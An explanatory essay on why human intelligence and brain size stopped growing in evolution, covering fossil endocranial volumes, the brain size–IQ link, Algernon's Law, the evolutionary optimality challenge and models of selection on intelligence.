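# Why evolution did not make humans smarter: local optimum or hard ceiling

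## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and most of the difference arose within the past three million years. But average brain size has not risen for at least ten thousand years, probably for much longer, and it may have fallen. Intelligence seems like it should nearly always help an animal feed itself, avoid danger and raise young, so the halt needs explaining. Friedman raises the same puzzle about living people in *Why isn’t Everyone a Genius?*, asking why everybody isn't smart when being smart is useful and some people prove it is possible.

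Intelligence here means an individual's general ability to learn, reason and solve new problems, as distinct from the accumulated knowledge of a society. A physicist today knows far more than a forager did 50,000 years ago, but that alone is not evidence that the physicist has a better brain.

### The fossil record

Brains rarely fossilize, so researchers estimate brain size from the volume of the space inside the skull (the endocranial volume), which tracks it closely. They measure this volume by sinking a cast of the space in water or by CT scan. The two methods usually agree, though they gave 870 and 959 ml for one skull from Java. The figures below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) and cover hominins, which are humans and their extinct relatives on our side of the split from chimpanzees.

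| Species | Approximate date | Mean volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million years ago | 300–350 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million years ago | 825 ml | 4 |
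| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 50,000–12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, recent | today | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Chimpanzee brains average 405 ml, so for the first few million years hominin brains were no larger than an ape's. Brain size almost exactly tripled from *Australopithecus afarensis* to living people, but this increase did not happen in every hominin branch. *Homo naledi* still had a brain of about 512 ml some 300,000 years ago, and *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island, had a brain of 426 ml about 100,000 years ago.

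Brain size grew in bursts. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils and checked which stretches of it differed from a random walk. Brain size changed little between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago. It then grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level until about 700,000 years ago, and grew again until roughly 10,000 years ago. It has decreased slightly since. Gingerich grouped the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, so the date when growth ended is approximate.

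More detailed work on our own species puts the plateau earlier. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, scanned 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils and found that brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago. The braincase kept getting rounder, however, and reached its present form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the brain could still have been changing internally while its volume stayed the same.

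In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body mass and repeating their models over 1,000 possible family trees. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later ones, including *Homo sapiens*. This does not fit well with a plateau of 300,000 years. Tattersall and colleagues argue instead that most increases coincide with the arrival of a new species. Püschel's group did more to handle the uncertainties of dating and classification. Their result also suits the question better, because natural selection in the ordinary sense works through competition among members of a species.

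### Whether brains have shrunk

The last two rows of the table differ by 169 ml, or 11 percent. Researchers still dispute whether that drop is real and when it happened.

In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) analyzed 987 skulls using change-point analysis, a kind of regression that estimates when a trend changes. They found that the trend in brain size bent upward 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, and that brain size declined within the last 3,000 years. Drawing on a comparison with ants, they proposed that each member of a complex society could manage with a smaller brain once the group could store knowledge and divide up the thinking.

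Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalyzed the same data and found it heavily skewed toward recent skulls. Of the 987 skulls, 578 dated from the last hundred years and came from just two sources, while only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period in question. When they averaged the skulls within each century and gave each century equal weight, the decline disappeared. They concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

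In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva's group objected that averaging by century gives a single skull from a thinly sampled century the same weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They dropped one questionable collection, added skulls from the gap, and ran a much simpler comparison. *Homo sapiens* skulls older than 11,700 years average 1,458 ml (136 skulls), and the averages for three samples of recent people are 100 to 150 ml lower. The group conceded that uneven sampling may make their estimated date for the decrease too recent, though Henneberg's earlier survey of more than 14,000 skulls had also placed most of it in the last 3,000 years.

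A drop in brain size seems likely, but its timing is less certain. Some of it may reflect smaller bodies, because people shrank over the same period. Neither camp finds any upward trend in *Homo sapiens* before the possible drop, and that is more useful for the question here.

The record also counts against the simplest explanation, that brains grew until they could grow no further. A ceiling on size would explain why growth stopped but not why brains then shrank. The average brain is also well below the largest size a human body can support. Tattersall and colleagues report Ice Age skulls of up to 1,775 ml and recent ones of up to 1,730 ml, about 400 ml above today's mean.

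### How far size stands in for intelligence

Among living people, those with larger brains score somewhat higher on intelligence tests. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities are related, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation). In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) pooled 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people and found *r* = 0.24. They also repeated the calculation with many different choices of data and method. Most reasonable versions gave a value in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of variation that the two quantities have in common, which is about 6 percent for *r* = 0.24.

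Early estimates were much higher, starting with 0.51 in the first brain-scan study, and fell as samples grew. The estimate has risen slightly with more recent large samples. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) cites 0.275 from 18,363 people, and *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) rounds it to 0.3. About 0.25 is a fair working value.

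The link between brain size and intelligence is probably causal. Lee and Morris (2025) point out that the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ, so differences between families cannot fully explain the link. In one genetic comparison, all 24 of the variants most firmly associated with brain volume shifted IQ in the matching direction, but only 151 of the 243 variants associated with IQ had matching effects on brain volume. We would expect this pattern if brain size were one of several causes of intelligence. Lee and Morris caution that the pattern weakens as larger studies add more variants. Volume may be a rough proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. Even so, in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) thought the evidence good enough to take up the hypothesis that selection for intelligence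 drove the growth in brain size seen in fossils.

The modern correlation between brain volume and IQ cannot by itself explain the difference in intelligence between humans and australopiths. Brain volume today has a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of about 145 ml, and IQ has one of 15 points. With *r* = 0.24, an extra 145 ml goes with an extra 3.6 points. *Australopithecus afarensis* had a brain 884 ml smaller than that of living people, a gap of about six standard deviations, so the correlation would give it an IQ of roughly 78, which is implausibly high. Either the difference between humans and australopiths involved a great deal besides volume, or volume mattered far more across species than it does among living people.

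By the same calculation, the recent drop in brain size would mean a loss of two to four points, too few to call a collapse of intelligence, even if the relation between size and intelligence held over time. That relation may not hold. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that brains shrank because symbolic thought, which arrived with language, worked better and needed less brain tissue. Men's brains are also substantially larger than women's on average, yet *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in mean intelligence between the sexes. So the plateau in brain size is only indirect evidence about intelligence, and the fossil record contains nothing more direct.

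### Fitness, heritability and the landscape

Fitness is expected reproductive success, or roughly the average number of surviving offspring that organisms of a given type leave. It is the only quantity that natural selection tends to raise. If a genetic variant makes its carriers cleverer, happier and longer-lived, but they average 2.0 children while everyone else averages 2.1, selection will make the variant rarer.

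Selection changes a population only where the differences between individuals are partly genetic. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for, within one population living in one range of environments. It does not measure how far genes build the trait, though people often read it that way. For example, genes direct the development of five fingers on a hand, but the number of fingers has low heritability because most people with fewer than five lost one in an accident.

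The breeder's equation connects the two ideas:

R = h² × S

Here S is the average of the parents, weighted by number of children, minus the average of their whole generation. h² is heritability (strictly, the part due to genetic effects that simply add up), and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average if the environment stays the same. With a heritability of 0.5, parents who average 2 IQ points above their generation raise the next generation's average by 1 point. That is fast in evolutionary terms, because a hundred generations take only about 2,500 years.

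Intelligence is a polygenic trait, which means that thousands of genetic variants each influence it by a tiny amount. Geneticists find these variants by testing millions of sites in the genome, one at a time, for a correlation with test scores in very large samples. A polygenic score is the sum of a person's variants, each weighted by its measured association. The score could be misleading if it also reflected family circumstances. One way to check is to use only the genetic differences that arise because each child inherits one of a parent's two gene copies at random. Lee and Morris report that the score kept about 80 percent of its apparent effect on IQ under this check.

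In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, now the usual picture of how selection moves a population. Each point on the landscape is a possible genetic design, and its height is that design's fitness. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes scatter a population around its current position, and selection moves it uphill in small steps. The population may stop at a local optimum, a peak from which every small change leads down, even if a higher peak lies across a valley. The real landscape has thousands of dimensions, and its heights shift when the climate or surrounding organisms change. Because height measures only fitness, the highest peak might belong to a creature of modest intelligence.

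### Four meanings of "could not get smarter"

The sentence "humans could not get smarter" has at least four readings, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

It may mean that selection could have made humans smarter, but smarter humans would have had fewer surviving children. A bigger or more active brain would have needed more food or made birth more dangerous, and the added intelligence would not have made up for the children lost as a result. On this reading, our ancestors were already at the global optimum.

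Alternatively, better designs existed that would have left more descendants even under ancestral conditions, but selection did not reach them. The intermediate steps may have reduced fitness, the necessary mutations may never have occurred, or selection may still have been improving the design when farming replaced foraging.

A much stronger claim is that no arrangement of neurons could think much better than a human brain does, because nerve signals have a top speed and cells have a minimum size. If this is true, there is a hard ceiling, a level that no change can exceed, though only for brains made of neurons.

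The strongest claim is that thought itself has a limit near the human level, so no mind, whatever it is made of, can do much more than a human mind.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, work with the two weaker readings. For any proposed improvement to human beings, they ask why evolution has not already made it. They accept three kinds of answer, none of which requires a ceiling. The first is "altered tradeoffs", since a tradeoff that suited foragers may not suit people with plenty of food. The second is "evolutionary incapacity". The third is "value discordance", which means that people want things other than offspring, so a design that is best for fitness may still be poor by human standards.

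The readings are compatible. Trade-offs might have stopped the brain from evolving further well before it reached the limit of what neurons can do, and that limit might be well below what other materials allow. An engineered mind would escape the first three limits, at least as they apply to brains, but not the fourth.

Running speed shows how wide such gaps can be. The fastest human sprinters reach about 45 kilometers per hour. A cheetah reaches roughly 100 with the same basic kinds of muscle and bone, so these materials can move an animal faster than humans run. But human legs also have to walk all day and carry loads without needing too much food, and a forager built like a cheetah would probably have left fewer children. In 1997 a jet-powered car passed 1,200 kilometers per hour in the Nevada desert. No mammal has evolved wheels or jet engines, because no series of small, useful steps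 leads from a leg to a wheel on an axle, let alone to a jet engine. The speed of light, the limit for any object, is about a million times the car's speed.

Intelligence may not resemble speed in this respect, and some traits are close to their physical limits. But a good trade-off would also keep a trait at one level for a long time. Friedman compares a race car with a family van. The race car is often in the shop, which is worthwhile when being slightly faster wins the race. The van's maker gives up some performance for reliability because being slightly faster brings the van no such advantage.

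## The argument that evolution would already have made any easy improvement

According to this argument, if a simple change could make people much cleverer without any drawback, natural selection would have spread it long ago. Any such change that people still lack must therefore have a drawback.

### Where the argument came from

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) contains the best-known form of the argument: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote it, as a web page about improving the brain with surgery and electrodes. The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon". Surgeons make the mouse far more intelligent and then do the same for a man, Charlie Gordon. The mouse declines and dies, and Charlie works out that he will lose everything he has gained.

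Yudkowsky argued that because the human brain had grown recently and fast, most of its mechanisms for reasoning were young, and few could yet depend on one another so heavily that changing one would break the rest. Evolution should therefore have found improvements easily. Yudkowsky concluded that if a simple mutation could still greatly increase intelligence, it must have side effects that outweigh the gain. The brain's youth is an odd premise for this conclusion, because selection may not have had time to make all the easy improvements.

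Yudkowsky meant the law as a warning to experimenters. He worried that somebody would push a wire into their own frontal cortex and expect to become a superman. He compared the law to Murphy's law, which engineers keep in mind but don't take literally. In a December 1996 message, *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, he said he expected "minor counterexamples" to it.

That message went to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to use technology to escape the limits of human biology. In *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a reply there to a discussion of nootropics (drugs meant to improve thinking), Yudkowsky (1997) listed three kinds of drawback to greater intelligence. Cleverer people might anger their neighbors or lose interest in having children. Intelligence might run into a biological limit, such as the width of the mother's hips or the energy that neurons burn. Or one mental ability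 might grow only by taking resources from another, which he considered the main point of the law.

To show how bad a trade this last kind could be, Yudkowsky imagined two abilities that each search a branching tree of possibilities. One looks ten steps ahead and considers four options at each step. The other looks five steps ahead and considers sixteen. Each search needs about a million neurons, since 4¹⁰ and 16⁵ both equal 1,048,576. If the deep search takes over the wide one's neurons, it reaches only about 10.5 steps. If the wide search takes over instead, it considers about 18 options at each step. The brain loses one ability completely, and the other improves by 5 or 14 percent. These numbers hold only if the number of neurons a search needs grows exponentially with its depth, and it is unclear how much of human thinking works like that.

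Anders Sandberg had started that exchange by doubting that any nootropic could be free of side effects. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the idea into a method. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?", a question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. They define an enhancement as something that improves part of a person beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new capacity, such as a magnetic sense. It need not be worth having, so sweat glands that produced more sweat would count. In their 2021 update, Bostrom and colleagues added the word "beneficial" to the question, limiting it to enhancements that would do people good. The question may have a reassuring answer, whereas Yudkowsky had asserted that there is a drawback.

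Gwern Branwen's essay *The Algernon Argument* (2010) applies the reasoning to drugs and supplements that people take to think better. Branwen is doubtful about most of them but more hopeful about stimulants and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. The efficient-market hypothesis in finance has the same structure. If a simple trading rule beat the market, traders would already be using it, and their trades would have removed the profit.

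### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. In the ancestral environment, mostly one of foraging, a more intelligent person had higher fitness, other things being equal.
2. If a simple change could produce much more intelligence, mutation would have produced it, or something with the same effect, in some of our ancestors.
3. If the change raised fitness overall, selection was strong enough to spread it.
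4. There was enough time for it to reach nearly everyone.
5. So if a simple change would make people much more intelligent and they still lack it, the change had a cost in the ancestral environment at least as large as its benefit.

Let *b* be the fitness that a change adds through extra intelligence, and *c* the fitness it removes through its other effects. Selection favors the change if *b* is greater than *c*, and by premises 2 to 4, a change that selection favors would have spread. This change has not spread, so *c* is at least as large as *b*. Since *b* is above zero by premise 1, *c* must be above zero too.

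The argument needs Premise 1 because without it, the change may have no hidden drawback. If extra cleverness did not affect the number of children a forager raised, *b* was zero, and the change could be missing simply because selection did not favor it. An engineer could then make the improvement without a tradeoff.

Yudkowsky's law is limited to changes that are "simple" and "major", which supports the argument's other premises. A simple change needs only one mutation, or a few that each help on their own. A major change can greatly affect fitness and so spread fast. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a variant with a 10 percent fitness advantage takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years, to go from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it, while one with a 0.1 percent advantage takes 230,000 years. The argument is therefore strong for single changes with large benefits but much weaker for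 thousands of tiny ones, which account for most inherited differences in intelligence between people.

Premise 2 is harder to judge, because embryonic development may not be able to produce a change that looks simple to an engineer. Hook (1997), in *Re: Algernon and Nootropics*, objected that evolution works step by step, and that each step must both help the animal and fit the way its embryo develops. In a related message, Hook gave the example of the nautilus, a relative of the squid. Its eye would work better with a lens like the squid's, but it has never evolved one. Hook concluded that its development does not allow it. But a hidden disadvantage would also explain the missing lens, and it is similarly difficult to tell which explanation applies to human intelligence.

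Brain size is a better case for premise 2. People already differ in it, partly for genetic reasons, and Bostrom and colleagues note that its rapid growth among our ancestors suggests fairly simple genetic control. Larger brains were therefore always available for selection to favor.

### What the conclusion covers

The drawback in step 5 is having fewer surviving children under ancestral conditions, which may matter little to people today. The argument also leaves open the cause of this loss, which could be hunger, a dangerous birth, a weaker memory for places or something nobody has thought of.

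The law applies only to simple changes. Yudkowsky expected engineers to get around it by designing packages of changes that compensate for one another. Each change would be harmful alone, so evolution would need eons to assemble the package, but a designer could make all the changes at once.

The argument does not apply to artificial minds or to brains redesigned from the ground up. Mutation never produced either among our ancestors, so selection could not favor or reject them. Their absence from nature is no evidence about how well they would work or what drawbacks they would have.

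The argument therefore supports only one of the four readings of "humans could not get smarter", namely that smarter humans would have had fewer surviving children, and it supports that reading only for simple changes. If premise 2, 3 or 4 is false, there may have been better designs that selection never reached.

### Ways to meet the challenge

The three kinds of answer that Bostrom and colleagues give address different parts of the argument. People who appeal to altered trade-offs or value discordance can accept that the change had a drawback and still want it today, while those who appeal to evolutionary incapacity reject one of premises 2 to 4.

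Trade-offs change when people gain new resources or face new demands. Food is more plentiful now, so an office worker would hardly notice the extra calories that a more active brain burned. Demands on attention have also changed. A forager absorbed in one thing could miss a predator, but many people now have to concentrate on a page or a spreadsheet for hours. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that people might benefit from more sustained focus, even if they noticed less around them.

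Arithmetic is similar. Bostrom and Sandberg report that foragers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and that the brain handles relations between numbers with circuits closely linked to spatial attention. Strengthening spatial attention might improve arithmetic but reduce awareness of the periphery. These examples are illustrations, and the idea that distractible foragers left more children is a guess.

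In cases of value discordance, the change would reduce fitness even today, but people want it anyway. Michael Bowling had already written on the Extropians list that his growing intelligence might harm his genes without harming him at all. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of mathematical ability. Even if better mathematicians have always had fewer children, many people would still like to be better at mathematics, for their careers or for its beauty. But Bostrom and Sandberg say that anyone relying on this answer should be able to explain how the change reduces fitness, because an unknown effect might be a serious illness.

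Yudkowsky's condition is stricter. If a drug makes people cleverer but also makes them lose interest in having children, the loss of interest must be inherent in whatever makes them cleverer. If it is only a side effect of that particular chemical, a mutation could have made people cleverer without it, and the side effect doesn't explain why evolution didn't do so.

*What is Algernon's Law?*, an undated essay, addresses the question in one line, noting that people with higher IQs tend to have fewer children. This is a good example of higher intelligence going with lower fitness. But the pattern comes from modern societies, so it cannot explain why foragers did not evolve to be smarter.

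Evolutionary incapacity has three forms. The simplest is fundamental inability. No animal could grow a silicon chip, however useful one might be inside a brain, because DNA codes for proteins, and proteins work in water with weak chemical forces. Bostrom and Sandberg accept this explanation only if evolution had no other way to get the same result. If a chip only did the work of another gram of neurons, we would still have to explain why our ancestors did not evolve the extra gram.

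A species can also get stuck at a local optimum. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of ε4, a variant of the apolipoprotein E gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but also reduces childhood diarrhea and may protect the developing brain. Losing the variant would help older people but harm children. Keeping it active early in life and silencing it later would be better, but that would take further genetic changes. Bostrom and colleagues say evolution usually resolves such conflicts, often through other genes that counteract the harm, though this can take a long time.

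The remaining possibility is a lag, in which a useful variant exists but has not finished spreading. The clearest example is the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which began to spread 5,000 to 10,000 years ago and which only about 35 percent of adults have. For the brain, Bostrom and colleagues cite new variants of two genes involved in its development, which seemed to have arisen about 37,000 and 5,800 years ago and spread under strong selection. But some of the geneticists who reported these variants later looked for a link between them and IQ scores and found none.

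Often nobody knows which answer applies. Caffeine and modafinil let people sleep less, and if sleep only saved energy, well-fed people could safely cut back on it. But sleep has other functions that researchers understand poorly, so Bostrom and colleagues advise caution. They are more pessimistic when the evolutionary history is clear and none of the three answers fits it. If several plausible accounts of that history point in different directions, the decision becomes an ordinary gamble, and it may be worth waiting for more research. Even a convincing answer removes only one reason to doubt a drug, which may still fail for ordinary medical reasons.

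### Objections

Critics often say that the argument proves too much. The human body never evolved to make penicillin, which would have saved many lives, and the human brain did not evolve for reading and writing. If evolution had already made every easy improvement, neither penicillin nor writing should have helped anyone. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (JanBrauner, 2019) adds the examples of iodine supplements and coffee, both of which seem to work.

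None of these examples satisfies the premises. Making penicillin takes several specialized enzymes that animals lack, so no simple mutation would have given us the drug. Writing adds to what people know without changing the brains they inherit. No mutation can create iodine, because it is a chemical element, and supplements mostly bring people who lack it up to the level that a healthy brain reaches anyway. Coffee makes people more alert for a few hours, which is not a major gain in intelligence, and they may lose sleep as a result.

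These replies preserve the argument but narrow it from every possible way of helping people think to changes in quantities that the body already regulates, such as how many neurons grow, how much of a signaling chemical is released or how long childhood lasts. Mutations change such quantities often, so selection has had many alternatives to act on. The narrower argument still covers a larger brain and many of the drugs that people hope will make them smarter.

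Another objection is that failed drugs are only weak evidence for Algernon's law. People who tinker with a machine they don't understand usually make it worse, even if a better design exists. Bostrom and Sandberg themselves begin with the difficulty of ordinary medicine, which tries only to restore health and still often does harm. We should therefore expect most attempts at enhancement to fail whether or not evolution has tuned the brain well.

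Successful enhancements are more informative. If the law is right, a large gain in one ability should come with a loss somewhere else, as when mice that scientists engineered for better memory also became more sensitive to pain. But a believer can always suppose that the loss is somewhere nobody has looked. Naming the loss in advance helps, as Yudkowsky did when he guessed that ampakines, a class of experimental memory drugs, would impair memory for sequences and skills like catching a ball. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Ampakines*, replied that tests of crossing out digits and tapping fingers had found no sign of harm, though neither test measured quite what Yudkowsky had predicted.

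The third objection is that the argument assumes evolution had reached equilibrium. *What is Algernon's Law?* argues that the environment has changed too fast for evolution to keep up, so many improvements may still be available. Applied to modern life, this repeats the answer about altered trade-offs and doesn't change the conclusion about foragers. The objection is stronger when applied to the foragers themselves. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that our ancestors moved into new regions and faced shifting climates, new diseases and changing societies, so they were never perfectly adapted either.

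Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge treats evolution as better at optimizing than it is. Bostrom and colleagues reply that they use their method to look for ways in which evolution is *not* optimal. Someone who overrates evolution will at worst turn down enhancements that would have been safe. This is a reasonable defense for a person deciding whether to take a drug, but it is less useful to someone explaining the history of the brain, because the same mistake could lead them to believe in a drawback that never existed.

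Individuals also vary, even when the population's average is optimal. A commenter in the online discussion *Evolution's attempted blackmail of me* reasons that a small random change to some property of the brain should improve performance in about half of people. If the best value lies near the average, some people are below it and others above, so a small change in either direction helps one group and hurts the other. A large change moves nearly everyone past the best value. Small benefits for some people are therefore compatible with Algernon's law, which concerns major enhancements.

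The equilibrium objection matters more for some traits than for others. If Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz are right that brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, larger brains have had some 12,000 generations to spread. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, that is enough time for a variant with an advantage of only 0.1 percent to go from rare to common. A lag is therefore a poor explanation for the plateau in brain size, but a better one for the brain's internal organization, since the braincase was still changing shape until about 35,000 years ago.

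## Three ways selection can act on intelligence

Algernon's law assumes that smarter foragers left more children, other things being equal. This may be because intelligence was useful in itself, or because being smarter than their neighbors gave them an advantage. Intelligence may also have helped only up to a point. In each case, we would expect brains to grow differently and to stop growing for different reasons.

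### Three fitness functions

A fitness function gives the expected number of surviving offspring, *w*, for an individual whose trait has the value *z*. Here *z* is intelligence, or brain size where fossils are the only evidence. Under directional selection, fitness rises with the trait:

w = 1 + βz

Each extra unit of the trait adds β to fitness, however high the trait already is. Brains would keep growing until the favored variants had gradually spread to everyone and no available variant raised the trait further, or until something changed the fitness function. In practice, β probably shrinks as the trait increases. For example, a forager who already finds most of the food within reach has little to gain from searching more cleverly.

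Stabilizing selection has a fitness function shaped like a bell:

w = w_max × exp(−(z − θ)² / ω)

The optimum is θ, and ω sets the width of the bell. A population far below θ moves toward it quickly, slows as it approaches, and stops at θ, where there is nothing more to gain. If the climate or the food supply shifts the optimum, growth starts again, which would fit the bursts that Gingerich found in the fossil series. The function fits living people less well. As *Causes of maladaptation* points out, selection toward a single optimum would eventually remove all variation, yet people still differ in brain size and test scores, partly for genetic reasons. Either new mutations keep restoring the differences or the best value differs between people.

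Under relative selection, fitness depends on the gap between an individual and the population mean, *m*:

w = 1 + b(z − m)

Within a single generation, relative selection looks just like directional selection, because smarter individuals have more children in both cases. The difference appears in later generations. If everyone gains one unit of intelligence, everyone is fitter under directional selection, but nobody is fitter under relative selection because the gaps between individuals haven't changed.

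*The stagnation paradox* (Kokko 2021) describes a habitat that can feed two million animals. Half are an old type and half are a new type that is 70 percent fitter. After one round of competition, there are 1,259,260 of the new type and 740,740 of the old. Once the old type has died out, each remaining animal merely replaces itself, so average fitness is 1, not 1.7. Competitive improvement can even come with lower output. In a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, evolved strains outnumber their ancestors when the two grow together but yield fewer cells than the ancestors when each grows alone.

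### Why an arms race needs something to stop it

Biologists call this kind of escalation an arms race. To see what could end one, add a cost that doesn't depend on rivals:

w = 1 + b(z − m) − (k/2)(z − θ)²

Now θ is the level that would be best without competition, and *k* sets how fast the cost rises on either side of it. At the population mean, *m*, the slope of this function is b − k(m − θ). The reward for beating rivals, *b*, is the same whether the mean is low or high, so competition always favors a higher level. The mean stops rising when the increasing cost cancels this reward, at m = θ + b/k, or earlier if the population has no heritable variation that selection can use. The reward could also shrink, for example if a costly trait reduced the population and left fewer rivals to beat, but growth would still stop because of the cost.

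At that point everyone is smarter than θ, and the average person bears the drawbacks of the extra intelligence without gaining an advantage over others. Algernon's law still holds, because a mutation that made one forager smarter without any drawbacks would spread even if it did nothing for the group.

The costs of a trait may not catch up with its benefits, however. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, modelled males that compare a signal, such as a horn, and back down when the rival's is bigger. Larger bodies make rivals more dangerous, so a signal that makes them back down becomes more valuable as bodies grow. In this model, aggression always settles at a fixed level, but signals and bodies can keep growing at an accelerating rate if the threat from rivals outweighs natural selection against large signals. The runaway also requires the signal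 to be honest, meaning that bigger horns go with bigger bodies. The equivalent for intelligence would be a display of wit or skill that a dull person couldn't fake.

Relative selection can also preserve differences. According to *Competition and body size* (1986), when being larger than one's competitors is an advantage, no single size or narrow range of sizes can be stable. Friedman reaches a similar conclusion from the example of giraffes. If most giraffes are short, a tall one has the high leaves to itself. As tall giraffes become common, they strip those leaves, until a long neck provides just enough extra food to offset its disadvantages and shorter giraffes do equally well. By the same reasoning, smart people would lose some of their advantage as they became common, because others would already be doing what only smart people can do. In equilibrium, people at every level of intelligence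 would have the same number of children on average. But if a very clever person needs clever partners to get much done, the advantage could instead grow as such people become more common.

### What ancestors may have needed intelligence for

The main explanations of human brain growth differ in which of these functions they imply. Ecological accounts emphasize finding, storing and processing food. A buried root is no harder to find when foragers get smarter, so the returns to intelligence should diminish and brains should settle near an optimum. Social accounts emphasize outwitting other people, seeing through their tricks and forming alliances against them. These problems get harder as everyone gets smarter, and selection depends on how smart a person is relative to others.

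Mate choice can also cause runaway selection. If some women prefer clever men, their children tend to inherit both the cleverness and the preference for it, so the two can increase together over generations. Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, showed that this can happen even when the trait and the preference are not genetically linked, if females adjust their preferences to the males around them. Runaway traits are often much more elaborate in one sex, like the peacock's tail, whereas men and women have about the same average intelligence. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, but weaker evidence against a version in which both sexes choose. Friedman suggests that a smart woman was better able to attract a good mate and to avoid men who would not help raise her children.

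A fourth explanation is that large brains evolved for learning from others. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* shows that this explanation overlaps with the others. Almost any skill, from making stone tools to charming a mate, can favor larger brains if it is mentally demanding, requires accurate copying and leads to more offspring. This makes the account flexible but hard to test against the others.

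Comparisons between living species have given mixed answers. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that primate brain size is consistently linked to ecological factors, especially diet, with some evidence for a link to social life as well. In carnivores, the most notable correlate was home range size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found that primate species that travel farther each day to forage have larger brains. Population density, a stand-in for social complexity, had a much weaker effect on whole-brain size, but its effect on one region at the front of the brain was about as large as that of travel distance.

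*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains why such correlations can't settle the question. Living in large groups might favor large brains, but large brains that evolved for another reason might also make large groups possible. The paper recommends building models that simulate brain growth from stated causes and checking the results against fossils.

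### A model that grows a brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built the best-known model of this type. It follows only females, each of whom divides her energy at every age among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which she uses to get more energy. Mutations change how she divides it. The simulation ends when no rare mutant that divides her energy differently can leave more offspring.

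A female faces four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another female, or with a partner against another pair. Her success depends on her competence relative to the difficulty of the challenge. Challenges from nature have a fixed difficulty, but the difficulty of a contest is the rivals' competence, which evolves.

Thirteen of the model's inputs come from measurements, including the energy that brain tissue uses and the size of a newborn's brain. Nine others, such as the energy needed to store a memory, are reasonable guesses. González-Forero and Gardner then searched for the mixture of the four challenges that best reproduced an adult woman's brain and body. The best fit was 60 percent alone against nature, 30 percent cooperation against nature, 10 percent competition between groups and no competition between individuals. It gave a brain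 of 1.28 kg, compared with an observed figure of about 1.3 kg.

Those percentages are shares of the challenges that the simulated females faced, not shares of the brain growth that each challenge caused. Ecological challenges alone produced brains and bodies on the scale of Neanderthals. Adding cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills instead of growing a larger brain herself. Competition between groups, which also involves a partner, generally had the same effect.

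When cooperation was also common, competition between groups could set off arms races, but large brains never lasted. Brain size rose and fell in cycles or eventually collapsed. Against large-brained rivals, energy became so hard to get that growing a brain was no longer an advantage, and females put their energy into early reproduction instead. Competition between individuals could also stop brains from growing at all, though with some settings it produced large brains on bodies smaller than a human's. So an arms race limited by energy may collapse instead of leveling off.

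This is some evidence for ecology, but I would not put much weight on the zero for individual competition.

The nine guessed inputs were chosen to fit human growth when females faced only ecological challenges, which gave ecology an advantage. The model also has no males, so it leaves out rivalry over mates, where the stakes may have been highest. McElreath's *Sizing up human brain evolution* (2018) adds that some results depend on details, such as exactly how skill turns into reproductive success, and that the model leaves out cultural dynamics.

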